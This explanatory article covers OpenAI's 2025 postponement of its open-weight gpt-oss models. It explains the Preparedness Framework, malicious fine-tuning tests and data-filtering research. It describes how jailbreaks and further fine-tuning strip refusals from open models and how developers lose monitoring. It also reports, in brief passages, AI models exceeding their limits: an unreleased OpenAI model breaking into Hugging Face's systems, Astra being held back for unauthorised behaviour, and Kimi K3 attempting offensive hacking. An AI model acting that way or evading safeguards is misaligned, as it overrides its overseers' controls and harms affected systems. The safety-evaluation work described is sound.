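# OpenAI's Delay of Its Open-Weight Model for Safety Testing

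## Open-weight models and OpenAI's release policy

In July 2025 OpenAI postponed the release of a language model to run more safety tests. OpenAI intended to publish the model's weights, which it had not done for the models behind ChatGPT. Publishing them would let anyone download, run and change the model, which bears directly on safety. OpenAI released the model that August as gpt-oss. The company's own policy, the Preparedness Framework, set out what it required of a model before release.

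### Weights, and who holds them

A language model is a program that continues text. It computes each word from the text so far and a very large set of numbers called weights, or parameters. An algorithm sets the weights during training. The model repeatedly predicts the next word in a huge body of text, and after each batch of predictions the algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct words more likely. OpenAI trained GPT-2, its main language model of 2019, this way on 40 gigabytes of internet text, according to ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019). After training, the weights are stored in a file, and anyone with the file and a large enough computer can run the model. NTIA (2024), the US Commerce Department's agency for telecommunications and information policy, describes weights as the core component of an AI system.

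With a hosted model, the developer keeps that file on its own servers. Users send text and receive replies through an app or an API, which lets other companies' software use the model. The developer can see what people ask, block some requests, close accounts, and quickly change or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, the file is public. A hospital or a bank can run the model on its own machines without sending any data outside. This kind of on-premises use was one reason OpenAI's early partners were interested in gpt-oss, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025). But the developer cannot recall or repair a copy that somebody has already downloaded.

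SIIA (2024), a software industry trade association, passed on to NTIA a finer scale of model release. It starts with fully closed models and moves through hosted access, API access, and API access to fine-tuning before reaching "weights available". The scale then continues to releases of weights, data and code together, first with restrictions on use and then without.

An open-weight model is therefore not fully open source. Source code is the human-readable text from which a program is built, so a programmer who has it can read how the program works, change it and rebuild it. Weights are not readable in that way, and an outsider would need the training data and training code to rebuild a model from scratch. Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, accordingly credits open-weight models with only some of the benefits of open-source software. For gpt-oss, OpenAI published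 the weights, reference code for running them and the tools for formatting text, but it described the training data only in outline (mostly English, text only, with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge).

### How further training changes a model

People can change a model's weights without being able to read them, by fine-tuning the model. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a much smaller and more specialised set of examples. A law firm might fine-tune a model on contracts to improve its drafting. Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour as well as its skills, and it costs far less than the original training because the model already has its general abilities. Some developers offer fine-tuning of hosted models through an API and can inspect the examples that customers submit, but they can't do this when people fine-tune an open-weight model themselves.

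In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores instead of examples. The model attempts a task many times, a grader (often a program that checks an answer or runs code) scores each attempt, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI relied on this technique to build its reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. It trained gpt-oss with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers, and then with a large amount of reinforcement learning.

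Refusal training uses these same tools to teach a model to decline harmful requests. For gpt-oss, OpenAI used its own variant, deliberative alignment, in which the model learns the company's safety rules and practises reasoning about them before it replies. The training also aims to make the model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a refusal. The refusal behaviour is stored in the model's weights, so anyone who has the weights can train it out.

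### From GPT-2 to closed models

OpenAI had delayed the release of a model's weights before. When it announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it released only a small version with 124 million parameters, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", as quoted by ADTmag. A version with 355 million parameters followed in May and one with 774 million in August. In its six-month follow-up, OpenAI said its plan to release the largest model could still change if a research partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million version warranted it. It published the full 1.5-billion-parameter model with its code on 5 November 2019. Other groups had already released larger models by then, so the last stage of the delay can have given little protection. OpenAI said it had kept to the schedule to give the field a complete test case of a staged release.

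OpenAI intended to learn from each stage before moving to the next. It later told NTIA, in its comment on open model weights, that seeing no significant misuse of the smaller versions had given it the confidence to release the rest. Each stage provides evidence only about a weaker model than the one still to come, but it lets the company observe real users, which internal testing cannot do. In 2025 OpenAI released both sizes of gpt-oss on the same day and relied mainly on testing beforehand.

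OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020 and judged it much more capable than any earlier language model. It kept the weights closed and offered access through an API, which was the company's first product. Its main language models stayed closed for the next five years. During that time OpenAI openly released some other kinds of models, including Whisper, which transcribes speech, and CLIP, which matches images with text, but gpt-oss was its first open-weight language model since GPT-2.

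### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI has had a written policy for such decisions, the Preparedness Framework, since 2023, and it replaced the first version on 15 April 2025, three months before the delay. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI handles lesser harms, which can still be substantial, under other policies.

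OpenAI closely follows three areas of capability, which it calls Tracked Categories: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To qualify, an area must present a plausible and measurable route to severe harm. The harm must also be new, meaning that people could not cause it with the tools of about 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Persuasion, which the earlier version of the policy had covered, did not meet these criteria. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, made that omission their headline because it removed mass manipulation and disinformation from the policy.

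Each category has two thresholds. High capability means a model could significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes. Critical capability means it could create an unprecedented route to severe harm, and OpenAI then requires safeguards even during development. The question for gpt-oss was whether it reached the High threshold.

| Tracked Category | A model has High capability if it could... | What OpenAI then requires |
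|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat | strong security controls; safeguards against misuse before external release |
| Cybersecurity | automate whole cyber operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice | strong security controls; safeguards against misuse before external release; safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use |
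| AI self-improvement | help OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very able mid-career engineer as an assistant | strong security controls |

OpenAI's biological threshold is based on how much a model helps a novice compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. A model could therefore reach High even if equally capable models were already free to download. The Framework separately allows for marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools, in one situation. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that it announces the change, judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the other developer.

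OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. If the results leave doubt, the company can add "deep dives," such as probing by human experts or laboratory studies. The tests should approximate what a capable attacker could get out of the model, so OpenAI runs them at the highest settings on a version that hardly ever refuses. Under the policy, testing includes fine-tuning if the company plans to release the weights, and releasing an existing model's weights can prompt a fresh review. OpenAI regards any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model might do later, since people keep finding better ways to draw out its abilities. When that happens, the company can reassess any model, but it can tighten controls only on those it hosts.

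Under the 2025 version of its policy, OpenAI can release a model with a High finding only if it has safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Under the earlier policy, Goldman and Kahn report, the company would not release a model that presented more than a "medium risk". The 2025 version also dropped the labels "low" and "medium". To show that its safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI can argue that malicious users cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring would catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. Monitoring and access control both depend on OpenAI running the model. Either argument would be hard to make for a file that anyone can copy, so a High finding would have been a far more serious obstacle for gpt-oss than for a hosted model.

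Unlike the open-weight model, GPT-5, from the same summer, was a hosted model. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5's reasoning version could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the model as High capability as a precaution and turned on the corresponding safeguards. A company can take this kind of precaution when the safeguards exist and it controls the servers.

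The test results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from several parts of OpenAI. The group can determine whether a model has crossed a threshold or ask for more evidence. If a model has crossed one, the group assesses the safeguards and recommends release, further evaluation or different conditions. OpenAI's leadership, which the policy defines as the chief executive or a designee, makes the final decision and can act without the group's participation. Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms. A safety committee of the board can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

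OpenAI announced a revision of its Framework in 2026, after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another model, Astra, showed signs of Critical capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, said that the company needed an approach extending beyond the current Framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI has so far kept the 2025 terms and their meaning, although it now applies them to much stronger models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) applied the existing definition of Critical when it made Astra the first model to receive that designation, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still assesses the same three categories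 against High and Critical thresholds.

### The gpt-oss models

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 116.8 billion parameters for the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and 20.9 billion for the smaller, gpt-oss-20b. Both handle only text and use a mixture-of-experts design, which divides most of the weights into blocks and sends each token (a word or piece of a word) through only a few of them. The larger model therefore uses about 5.1 billion parameters per token and the smaller about 3.6 billion. OpenAI also compressed most of the weights to 4.25 bits each, so gpt-oss-120b runs on a single data-centre graphics chip with 80 gigabytes of memory and gpt-oss-20b needs only 16 gigabytes, which many laptops have. The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the models, including commercially, and OpenAI added a short usage policy. In its launch post, the company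 claimed "near-parity" on core reasoning tests between gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini, a small hosted reasoning model it was then selling. The model card uses the more cautious word "approaches", and results varied by test. gpt-oss-120b did better than o4-mini on competition mathematics and health questions, but on a general-knowledge exam in 14 languages it averaged 81.3%, against 85.2% for o4-mini and 88.8% for o3, OpenAI's larger reasoning model.

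## The two postponements and the August 2025 release

OpenAI postponed the release of its open-weight model twice. Sam Altman, the chief executive, attributed the first postponement, in June 2025, to a research result and the second, in July, to safety testing. The company did not say which additional tests it meant, in July or when it released the model as gpt-oss. But dates in the documents published with the model place some of the testing before the July announcement and some after it.

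### From DeepSeek to the first postponement

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek shook the AI industry with R1, a low-cost open-weight reasoning model. US share prices fell sharply, according to BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* (2025). When a Reddit user asked Altman that month about releasing weights, he replied that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. Journalists often repeated the phrase, but in the full answer, which the programmer Simon Willison copied to his blog, Altman also said that not everyone at OpenAI agreed with him and that the question was not the company's highest priority.

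Two months later, on 31 March, Altman announced on X that OpenAI would release an open-weight reasoning model "in the coming months". The company gave no launch date at this point, SiliconANGLE (2025) noted. Altman promised to evaluate the model under the Preparedness Framework like any other, and to do "extra work" because other people would modify it after release, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is planning on launching its first open-weight model in years* (2025) reported. Johannes Heidecke, who led safety systems at OpenAI that year, wrote the same day that his team was particularly focused on adversarial fine-tuning, in which an attacker trains the model further. He said that outside experts would take part in the testing, and that OpenAI would not release a model it believed to pose catastrophic risks. OpenAI was therefore already working on this kind of test more than three months before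 the July postponement. Two weeks after the announcement, it replaced the Framework with the April 2025 version, and the tests it eventually published follow that version.

OpenAI attributed the plan to customer demand. In a statement that Willison (2025) also reproduced, Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, said that startups and developers wanted to fine-tune models for special tasks, run them on their own premises, adjust their response speed and keep full control of their data. Reporters put more weight on competition. The day after the release, The Information named DeepSeek as the impetus and predicted that an American alternative to the Chinese models would earn OpenAI goodwill from developers and the US government. OpenAI therefore had a commercial interest in releasing the model soon, and each postponement went against that interest.

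The first target was the end of June, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI postpones open-weight AI until summer*. On 10 June Altman wrote, without mentioning safety, that the model would come "later this summer but not June" because the research team had done "something unexpected and quite amazing". Gülen (2025) described this as a breakthrough in *OpenAI delays open-weight model launch to later this summer*, but nobody outside the company could judge it. Altman had not explained the remark a month later, when BGR advised readers not to get too excited about marketing language.

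Even so, Fortune (2025) reported on 19 June that OpenAI said it was stepping up its safety testing. The company expected some of its coming models to reach the High threshold for biology, including, according to Heidecke, "some of the successors" of o3. OpenAI trained gpt-oss with techniques similar to those behind o3, so it had reason to test the open-weight model closely too, although Heidecke did not link his forecast to that model.

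### The July postponement

By 10 July the launch seemed close. Citing The Verge, The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reported that OpenAI would release the model the following week, that it would perform about as well as o3-mini (another of the company's small reasoning models), and that it would be available on Microsoft Azure, Hugging Face and other platforms. A day later, Altman confirmed the planned date and withdrew it in the same post. "We need time to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas," he wrote, adding that OpenAI did not yet know how long this would take.

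News reports disagree about the day of this post because of time zones. X encodes the time of posting in each post's identification number. Frontpage, a mirror of the programmers' forum Hacker News, still links to Altman's post, and the number in the link gives 00:59 UTC on Saturday 12 July, which was 17:59 on Friday 11 July in San Francisco. *OpenAI delays launch of open-weight model*, the Hacker News discussion started by martinald (2025), is timestamped 1:07 am on 12 July, eight minutes after the post. It was already Saturday morning in Hong Kong, so Phillips, in *OpenAI delays its first open-source AI model in years challenging DeepSeek*, wrote that Altman had spoken on Saturday. Gizmodo (2025) gave 11 July in its own text above an embedded copy of the post dated 12 July. Time zones probably also explain why BGR dated the earlier announcement 11 June, while Gülen placed it on Tuesday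 10 June.

Altman argued for waiting because the release would be irreversible. He wrote that OpenAI trusted people to build great things with the model, but "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". Aidan Clark, the vice president of research who led the open-model team, made the same point: "This one can't be deprecated." OpenAI can deprecate, or retire from service, only the models it hosts, so any test that might change its decision to release gpt-oss had to come first.

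Clark also gave a broader reason than Altman, who mentioned only safety tests and high-risk areas. Clark called the model phenomenal in capability but said the team needed time to be sure of releasing something "we're proud of along every axis" (quoted in Silicon UK). That phrase covers ordinary quality as well as safety.

Altman also wrote, "This is new for us," a line that a Hacker News commenter mocked because of the company's name. The statement is only partly accurate, since OpenAI had held back the weights of GPT-2 in 2019 and released them in stages. But it had never released the weights of a reasoning model, and it had no smaller version already in public use to learn from.

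Altman did not name the tests or the areas. He also did not say whether an unexpected result had prompted the delay or the tests were simply unfinished, what result would have stopped the release, or whether the Safety Advisory Group had asked for more evidence, as the Preparedness Framework allows. OpenAI was more specific about GPT-6.1 Astra, a hosted model that it held back in September 2026 over its tendency towards unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*).

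### The release on 5 August

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025, 25 days after Altman's post. Altman presented them as the product of billions of dollars of research and as part of an "open AI stack created in the United States, based on democratic values". Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters that OpenAI saw open models as a complement to its other products. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, called the release a strategic response to open-source competition, although OpenAI cited user demand. Goldman also cited Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, who observed that OpenAI had used only publicly known architectural components. This allowed OpenAI to publish the weights without exposing the methods behind its best hosted models.

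At the press briefing, OpenAI declined to compare the general performance of its gpt-oss models with that of DeepSeek's or Alibaba's models, and left that to others. But in its safety documents, it compared gpt-oss with Chinese models on biology tests.

Two of those documents help reconstruct the delay. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports the Preparedness tests and the Safety Advisory Group's conclusion that the model did not reach High capability in biology or cybersecurity even after hostile fine-tuning. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes that process, which it calls malicious fine-tuning, in which OpenAI trained its own model to be as dangerous as possible in order to estimate the worst case. Neither document mentions the postponement or attributes any test to the extra weeks.

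Altman never listed the "high-risk areas," so this is a guess, but they were probably biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI fine-tuned the model for those two categories because it thought the model could plausibly reach High capability in them. It did not do the same for self-improvement, which it considered too far from the threshold. Biology was the more pressing of the two. On 17 July, six days after the postponement, OpenAI published the safety report for ChatGPT agent, a hosted model. It had decided to treat that model as High capability in biology, and Wallace and colleagues cite this decision as a reason to examine gpt-oss's biology skills with special care.

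### What the extra weeks contained

OpenAI's work on malicious fine-tuning began before the delay. Heidecke had announced such work in March, and Wallace and colleagues list 16 May 2025 as the date they consulted two of their sources of hacking exercises, which suggests that the cybersecurity part was under way by then. Readers of heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models* could easily and wrongly conclude that the July reservations led to the fine-tuning tests, because the article describes the two together.

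OpenAI commissioned outside biology tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, which must have finished them by 11 July, the day of Altman's post. Wallace and colleagues explain that the tests left out two open-weight models, Kimi K2 from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI and Qwen3 Thinking from Alibaba, because both appeared after SecureBio had completed its analysis. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 on 11 July, according to Gizmodo, and commenters on Hacker News, writing within hours of Altman's post, also described it as released that day.

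By the day of the postponement, SecureBio had tested gpt-oss both before and after malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI therefore already had a maliciously fine-tuned version of the model, and an outside organisation's results for it, when Altman said additional tests were needed.

Internally, OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528, an updated version of DeepSeek's model. It added Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking when they appeared "partway through our process", as it wrote in the model card. OpenAI could not have downloaded Kimi K2 before Moonshot published it, so it almost certainly ran the added comparisons during the 25 days. OpenAI published no calendar of its tests, so this is an inference from Kimi K2's launch date, which is better documented than Qwen3 Thinking's.

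OpenAI put fairly little work into these comparisons, running the Chinese models as published, without fine-tuning or web browsing, and using jailbreak prompts when they refused. The results still mattered to the case for release, because SecureBio had found the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally ahead of R1-0528, then the strongest open-weight model available for comparison. With results from the newer models, OpenAI could argue that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Part of that argument rested on a model that became public on the day of the postponement.

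OpenAI also sought outside advice on its method, though the timing is less certain. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the fine-tuning plans under a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI asked for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. I don't think this limit establishes when the review took place. It could reflect the length of the delay, since there were 16 working days between the postponement and the release. But 14 working days counted back from the original launch week lead to late June, which would fit a review aimed at the July date equally well.

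METR and the other reviewers probably gave their advice before the postponement, because SecureBio had tested a fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b by 11 July. The reviewers first saw results for o4-mini, and OpenAI then ran the fine-tuning experiments on gpt-oss-120b in light of their advice. The advice could have come later if OpenAI fine-tuned the model more than once and received it between rounds.

Comparing the early draft of the fine-tuning paper with the published version might settle the matter. METR had both, and originally mentioned differences between them in its account of how OpenAI responded to one recommendation. OpenAI asked METR to remove the reference, saying that pre-release drafts are confidential. METR removed it, disclosed the edit, and said its conclusions had not changed.

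The additional testing may also have included TroubleshootingBench, a set of questions about errors in laboratory procedures. OpenAI lists a new test of this kind among its responses to the reviewers. The test took some time to build. Biologists submitted more than 100 procedures from their own work, OpenAI narrowed these to 52, and 12 experts with doctorates answered questions to provide a human baseline. OpenAI did not date any of these steps, so the test could have been ready before 11 July. The paper cites the ChatGPT agent report of 17 July and gives 1 August as the date the team consulted Cybench, a public set of hacking exercises. These dates show that OpenAI was still working on the paper late in the delay, but not necessarily that it was still testing.

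OpenAI did all the work that can be confidently dated to after 11 July. The outside tests of laboratory knowledge had ended by then, and there is no record of any outside organisation testing the model during the extra weeks.

### Other explanations for the delay

Many people doubted that safety was the real reason. The most popular alternative explanation on Hacker News was that OpenAI had seen a strong competitor, Kimi K2, and wanted to improve its own model before launch. Others named Grok 4, a new model from Elon Musk's company xAI, or guessed that OpenAI's results were weak. These commenters offered no inside information. Gizmodo also reported the Kimi theory and noted that OpenAI had not confirmed it.

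The theory that Kimi K2 caused the delay has some circumstantial support. Silicon UK reported that OpenAI wanted to beat other open models, and OpenAI's refusal in August to publish general comparisons with Chinese models suggests some sensitivity on the subject. But if the theory is right, OpenAI must have assessed Kimi K2 and changed its plans within about a day. The two models were also not close substitutes. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, roughly eight times as many as gpt-oss-120b, and needs far more hardware, so OpenAI could offer something useful without beating it outright. Developers who spoke to The Information after the release said that gpt-oss matched or surpassed Chinese models while being much smaller, although this is weak evidence of how good the model was in July.

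Some commenters went further and argued that safety could not be the reason for the delay, because anyone can strip the refusals out of an open-weight model. That would be a good objection to spending the time on better refusal training, but it doesn't apply to the tests OpenAI published, in which the company removed the refusals before measuring what the model could do. Such tests can inform the decision to release even if no safeguard survives.

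A more plausible additional reason is that OpenAI wanted to improve the model's quality, which Clark's statement allows for. The Verge reported in July that the coming model was about as good as o3-mini, and the released gpt-oss-120b did better than o3-mini on OpenAI's main tests. The model could have improved in the meantime, but this is weak evidence because The Verge's comparison was loose, was made before the release, and may have referred to the smaller version.

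The most specific rumour came from Yuchen Jin, who wrote on X on 13 July that OpenAI had "realized a big issue just before release". Jin dismissed the Kimi theory, said the model was very powerful and much smaller than Kimi K2, and called the reason for the problem absurd but declined to give it. Gizmodo suggested that OpenAI might have to retrain the model, which could push the launch towards the autumn. Jin was right about the size, which makes the rumour a little more credible than the forum theories. But the size was easier to learn than the cause of a delay, and Jin gave no evidence for the flaw. OpenAI appears never to have responded to the rumour publicly.

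A full retraining is unlikely. OpenAI used 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips to train gpt-oss-120b, so 3,500 such chips could have repeated the run in the 25 days available, but that would have left no time to test the result. Wallace and colleagues also present SecureBio's earlier results as evidence about the released model. A smaller correction fits the documents better. The team ran its malicious fine-tuning on a "near-final checkpoint", a version saved shortly before the end of training, and described the checkpoint's capabilities as similar to those of the final model. OpenAI has not said what changed between that version and the released one, or whether it made the change before or after 11 July.

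## Which safeguards survive once weights are public

Altman argued for waiting on the grounds that OpenAI could not take the weights back after publishing them. Most protections around a hosted model are programs, records and staff on the developer's side, which do not come with the weights. The only protections that remain are those trained into the model, such as a tendency to refuse or a gap in its knowledge, and anyone who has the file can train the model again.

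### What the developer loses

A company that hosts a model can use separate programs to check each request before it reaches the model and each reply before it reaches the user. These filters can stop a dangerous answer even after a jailbreak succeeds, but they are not in the weights file. In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI warned that businesses would sometimes need extra safeguards to match the protections around its hosted models. It called the document a model card rather than a system card because other people would build the systems that run gpt-oss. A bank that offers gpt-oss to its customers has good reason to add filters, but someone planning an attack does not.

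Account bans also become less effective. OpenAI can close the account of a ChatGPT user who keeps asking for help with a weapon, but that person can still download gpt-oss and run it without an OpenAI account. Cloud companies that offer open-weight models can ban their own customers, but a banned customer can try another provider or run the model themselves.

The developer of a hosted model "can see who is using it for what", writes Hadley (2026) in *Guardrails Under Test*. A model on somebody's own machine sends no records back, so the developer loses the chance to catch a particular user and the evidence of misuse that would help it improve its defences. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that hackers like open-weight models because they can run them locally and change their settings. The article also cites a finding by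 the security company CrowdStrike that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

OpenAI cannot make users of an open-weight model install a safety patch. When it learns of a new jailbreak against ChatGPT, it can retrain the model or adjust a filter, and the change applies to every user. It can also publish a corrected version of gpt-oss, but people who downloaded the old version can keep using it. Users install security patches for ordinary software because the patches protect them. A patch that makes a model refuse more requests mostly protects other people, so the users OpenAI would most want to stop have good reason to keep the old version.

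OpenAI could remove gpt-oss from its download pages, but the Apache licence lets anyone pass copies on. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report as saying that nobody can roll back all existing copies of a model after a public download. A licence or usage policy may still give the developer legal grounds against someone who misuses the model, if the developer can find that person.

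The judgement that a model is safe enough to release therefore has to hold for as long as people keep copies of it, even if someone finds new ways to draw out its abilities. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, warned that the growing hacking skills of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as quoted in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

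However, a single irreversible release adds less risk if a rival is about to publish a comparable model, and open-weight models improve quickly. The institute put their lag behind the best closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. Wallace and colleagues gave comparisons with rival models more weight for gpt-oss than OpenAI had in previous releases, because the company would have no meaningful way to intervene after release.

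### Refusals and altered copies

Refusal training remains in the published weights and still affects a person who downloads gpt-oss and uses it unchanged, but further training can remove it. Researchers have tried to build safeguards that resist such tampering, but O'Brien and colleagues concluded from earlier studies that attackers could consistently undo the existing ones within several hundred fine-tuning steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights) or fewer. OpenAI easily removed the refusals from gpt-oss for its own tests.

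Once one person removes a model's refusals and publishes the result, users with no technical skill can download it. Wallace and colleagues note that people have published "uncensored" versions of many open models. The difficulty of removing refusals is therefore a poor guide to how many people can get a model without them.

Refusals can also weaken by accident. Organisations routinely fine-tune models on their own data, and O'Brien and colleagues cite several studies in which harmless fine-tuning undid safeguards. A hospital that adapts an open-weight model to its own paperwork could unintentionally make the model less cautious.

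Some open-weight models have few effective safeguards for an attacker to remove. In 2026, British and American government testers evaluated Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. The evaluation, published by the US standards agency NIST, found that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive hacking operations or developing exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws).

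### The biology data in gpt-oss

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing it from the training text. Refusal training leaves that knowledge in place. O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning typically adds a minimal "wrapper" on top of a model's abilities, and that a little more fine-tuning can revive an ability that seemed lost. If the model never learned the material, an attacker has to find it and teach it to the model, which should take more data, expertise and money.

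OpenAI filtered harmful content, especially hazardous knowledge about biology, out of the training text for gpt-oss. It used the filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material that it had built for GPT-4o, an earlier hosted model. It also cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half. This second measure was much less selective, since it removed biology text whether or not it was dangerous.

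Wallace and colleagues then checked whether halving the biology data had made a difference by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a small hosted model with similar scores on general science and mathematics tests. OpenAI had not halved the biology data for o4-mini, so the team expected it to do better on biology. They gave o4-mini the same training against refusals as gpt-oss so that refusals would not distort the result. The two models also scored about the same on biology, and Wallace and colleagues concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

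This is decent evidence that halving some of the biology data does little. A fact that appears in a thousand documents still appears in about five hundred after the cut, which is probably enough for a large model to learn it. Reasoning models may also answer many biology questions correctly through general scientific knowledge and careful thinking.

The comparison is much weaker evidence about filtering in general. Wallace and colleagues mention only the halving as a difference between the two models' data. OpenAI released o4-mini after GPT-4o and may well have applied the same hazard filter to it, in which case the comparison cannot show what that filter achieved. The two models may also differ in size, design and other training data, and any of these differences could have hidden a modest effect. Training gpt-oss twice, with and without the cut, would have been a cleaner experiment but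 very expensive. The size of the cut is also slightly unclear, because one passage in the paper describes halving several datasets, while a caption describes gpt-oss as having half as much biology data overall.

Wallace and colleagues also suggested, more reassuringly, that attackers may not gain much by training gpt-oss on additional biology text, since the missing half of the data made so little difference. That is plausible for the sort of text OpenAI halved but less convincing for the text the hazard filter removed, because a model may learn more from its first exposure to a subject than from further text on a subject it already knows. OpenAI's simulated attack relied mainly on reinforcement learning, so it did not directly test the effect of additional text either.

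OpenAI therefore had little reason to expect its data filtering to keep working as a safeguard after release. The case for publishing gpt-oss depended on the model's abilities being low enough to release it without a lasting safeguard.

### A controlled test of filtering

O'Brien and colleagues, of EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, ran the kind of experiment that the gpt-oss comparison lacked. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, using the same design and 550 billion tokens of text for each, and varied the filtering.

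The filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which the team had used a language model to compile from about 24,000 papers on biology with possible military or terrorist uses. More than 90% of documents passed this stage and needed no further review. A small language model trained on labelled examples then checked whether each remaining document contained the unwanted knowledge or only shared vocabulary with it. Running this model took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The strictest version of the experiment skipped the second stage and discarded everything the blocklist flagged, which was about 8% of documents in the main phase of training and 9% in a shorter final phase.

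The team tested the filtered models with questions about virology, genetic engineering and related subjects, which specialists had written to be harmless in themselves but close to dangerous knowledge. On the original multiple-choice test, always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also made a second version in which the model had to rate each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this harder version, but they did as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge and common sense.

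The filtered models also held up against attack. After the team fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, over about 10,000 steps, the filtered ones still showed less knowledge of the dangerous material than models with other protections. The abstract reports an improvement of more than an order of magnitude over safeguards added after the main training.

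The main alternative to filtering was circuit breaking, further training that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects and is meant to leave everything else intact. It did about as well as filtering when the attacker could only write prompts, and slightly better on the multiple-choice questions. But it quickly failed under fine-tuning, even on Wikipedia text unrelated to biothreats. A variant that trains the model against simulated interference with its internal signals failed in the same way.

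The team left out TAR, a well-known tamper-resistant training method. They considered it resource-intensive and delicate, and cited two earlier evaluations in which it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent. As of August 2025, then, the evidence was much stronger for keeping the knowledge out of a model than for tamper-resistant training.

The team also tried to teach the models falsehoods by having an AI model rewrite the biology papers with errors and adding the results to the training text. This did not improve on filtering, and it often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions. The team suspects that the false papers made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit patterns in the test.

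Filtering has a serious weakness, though, because a filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented this. None of the defences survived an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

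O'Brien and colleagues partly play down this weakness, arguing that a person could find the same information by using the search tool without the model. That is fair for looking up a single fact, but less persuasive for a model that searches many sources and combines what it finds. Wallace and colleagues write that in OpenAI's past work, web browsing substantially improved models' results on biology tests, and OpenAI trained gpt-oss to browse.

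It's also unclear how far the results extend to larger models. gpt-oss-120b has 17 times as many parameters as the models in this experiment, which had no training in reasoning or following instructions. The questions measured recall of facts, and a stronger model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology left in its training data. The attacks were larger than those in comparable earlier studies, but they took about 17 hours on two chips, whereas Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing.

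Even so, the experiment by O'Brien and colleagues went well beyond other work of the time. In 2025, for example, Lee and colleagues had tested a related approach on models of up to 500 million parameters, with at most 500 steps of hostile fine-tuning. The O'Brien experiment also suggests why halving the affected datasets did so little for OpenAI's model. O'Brien and colleagues discarded nearly all the text they could find on the subject, including many harmless documents.

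### Kimi K3.1 Pro and hacking skills

In October 2026 Moonshot AI tried a similar approach to hacking, on a far larger model of about 2.8 trillion parameters. It announced the model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on its Kimi blog on 23 October as a version of Kimi K3 with much more reinforcement learning, covering hundreds of subject areas.

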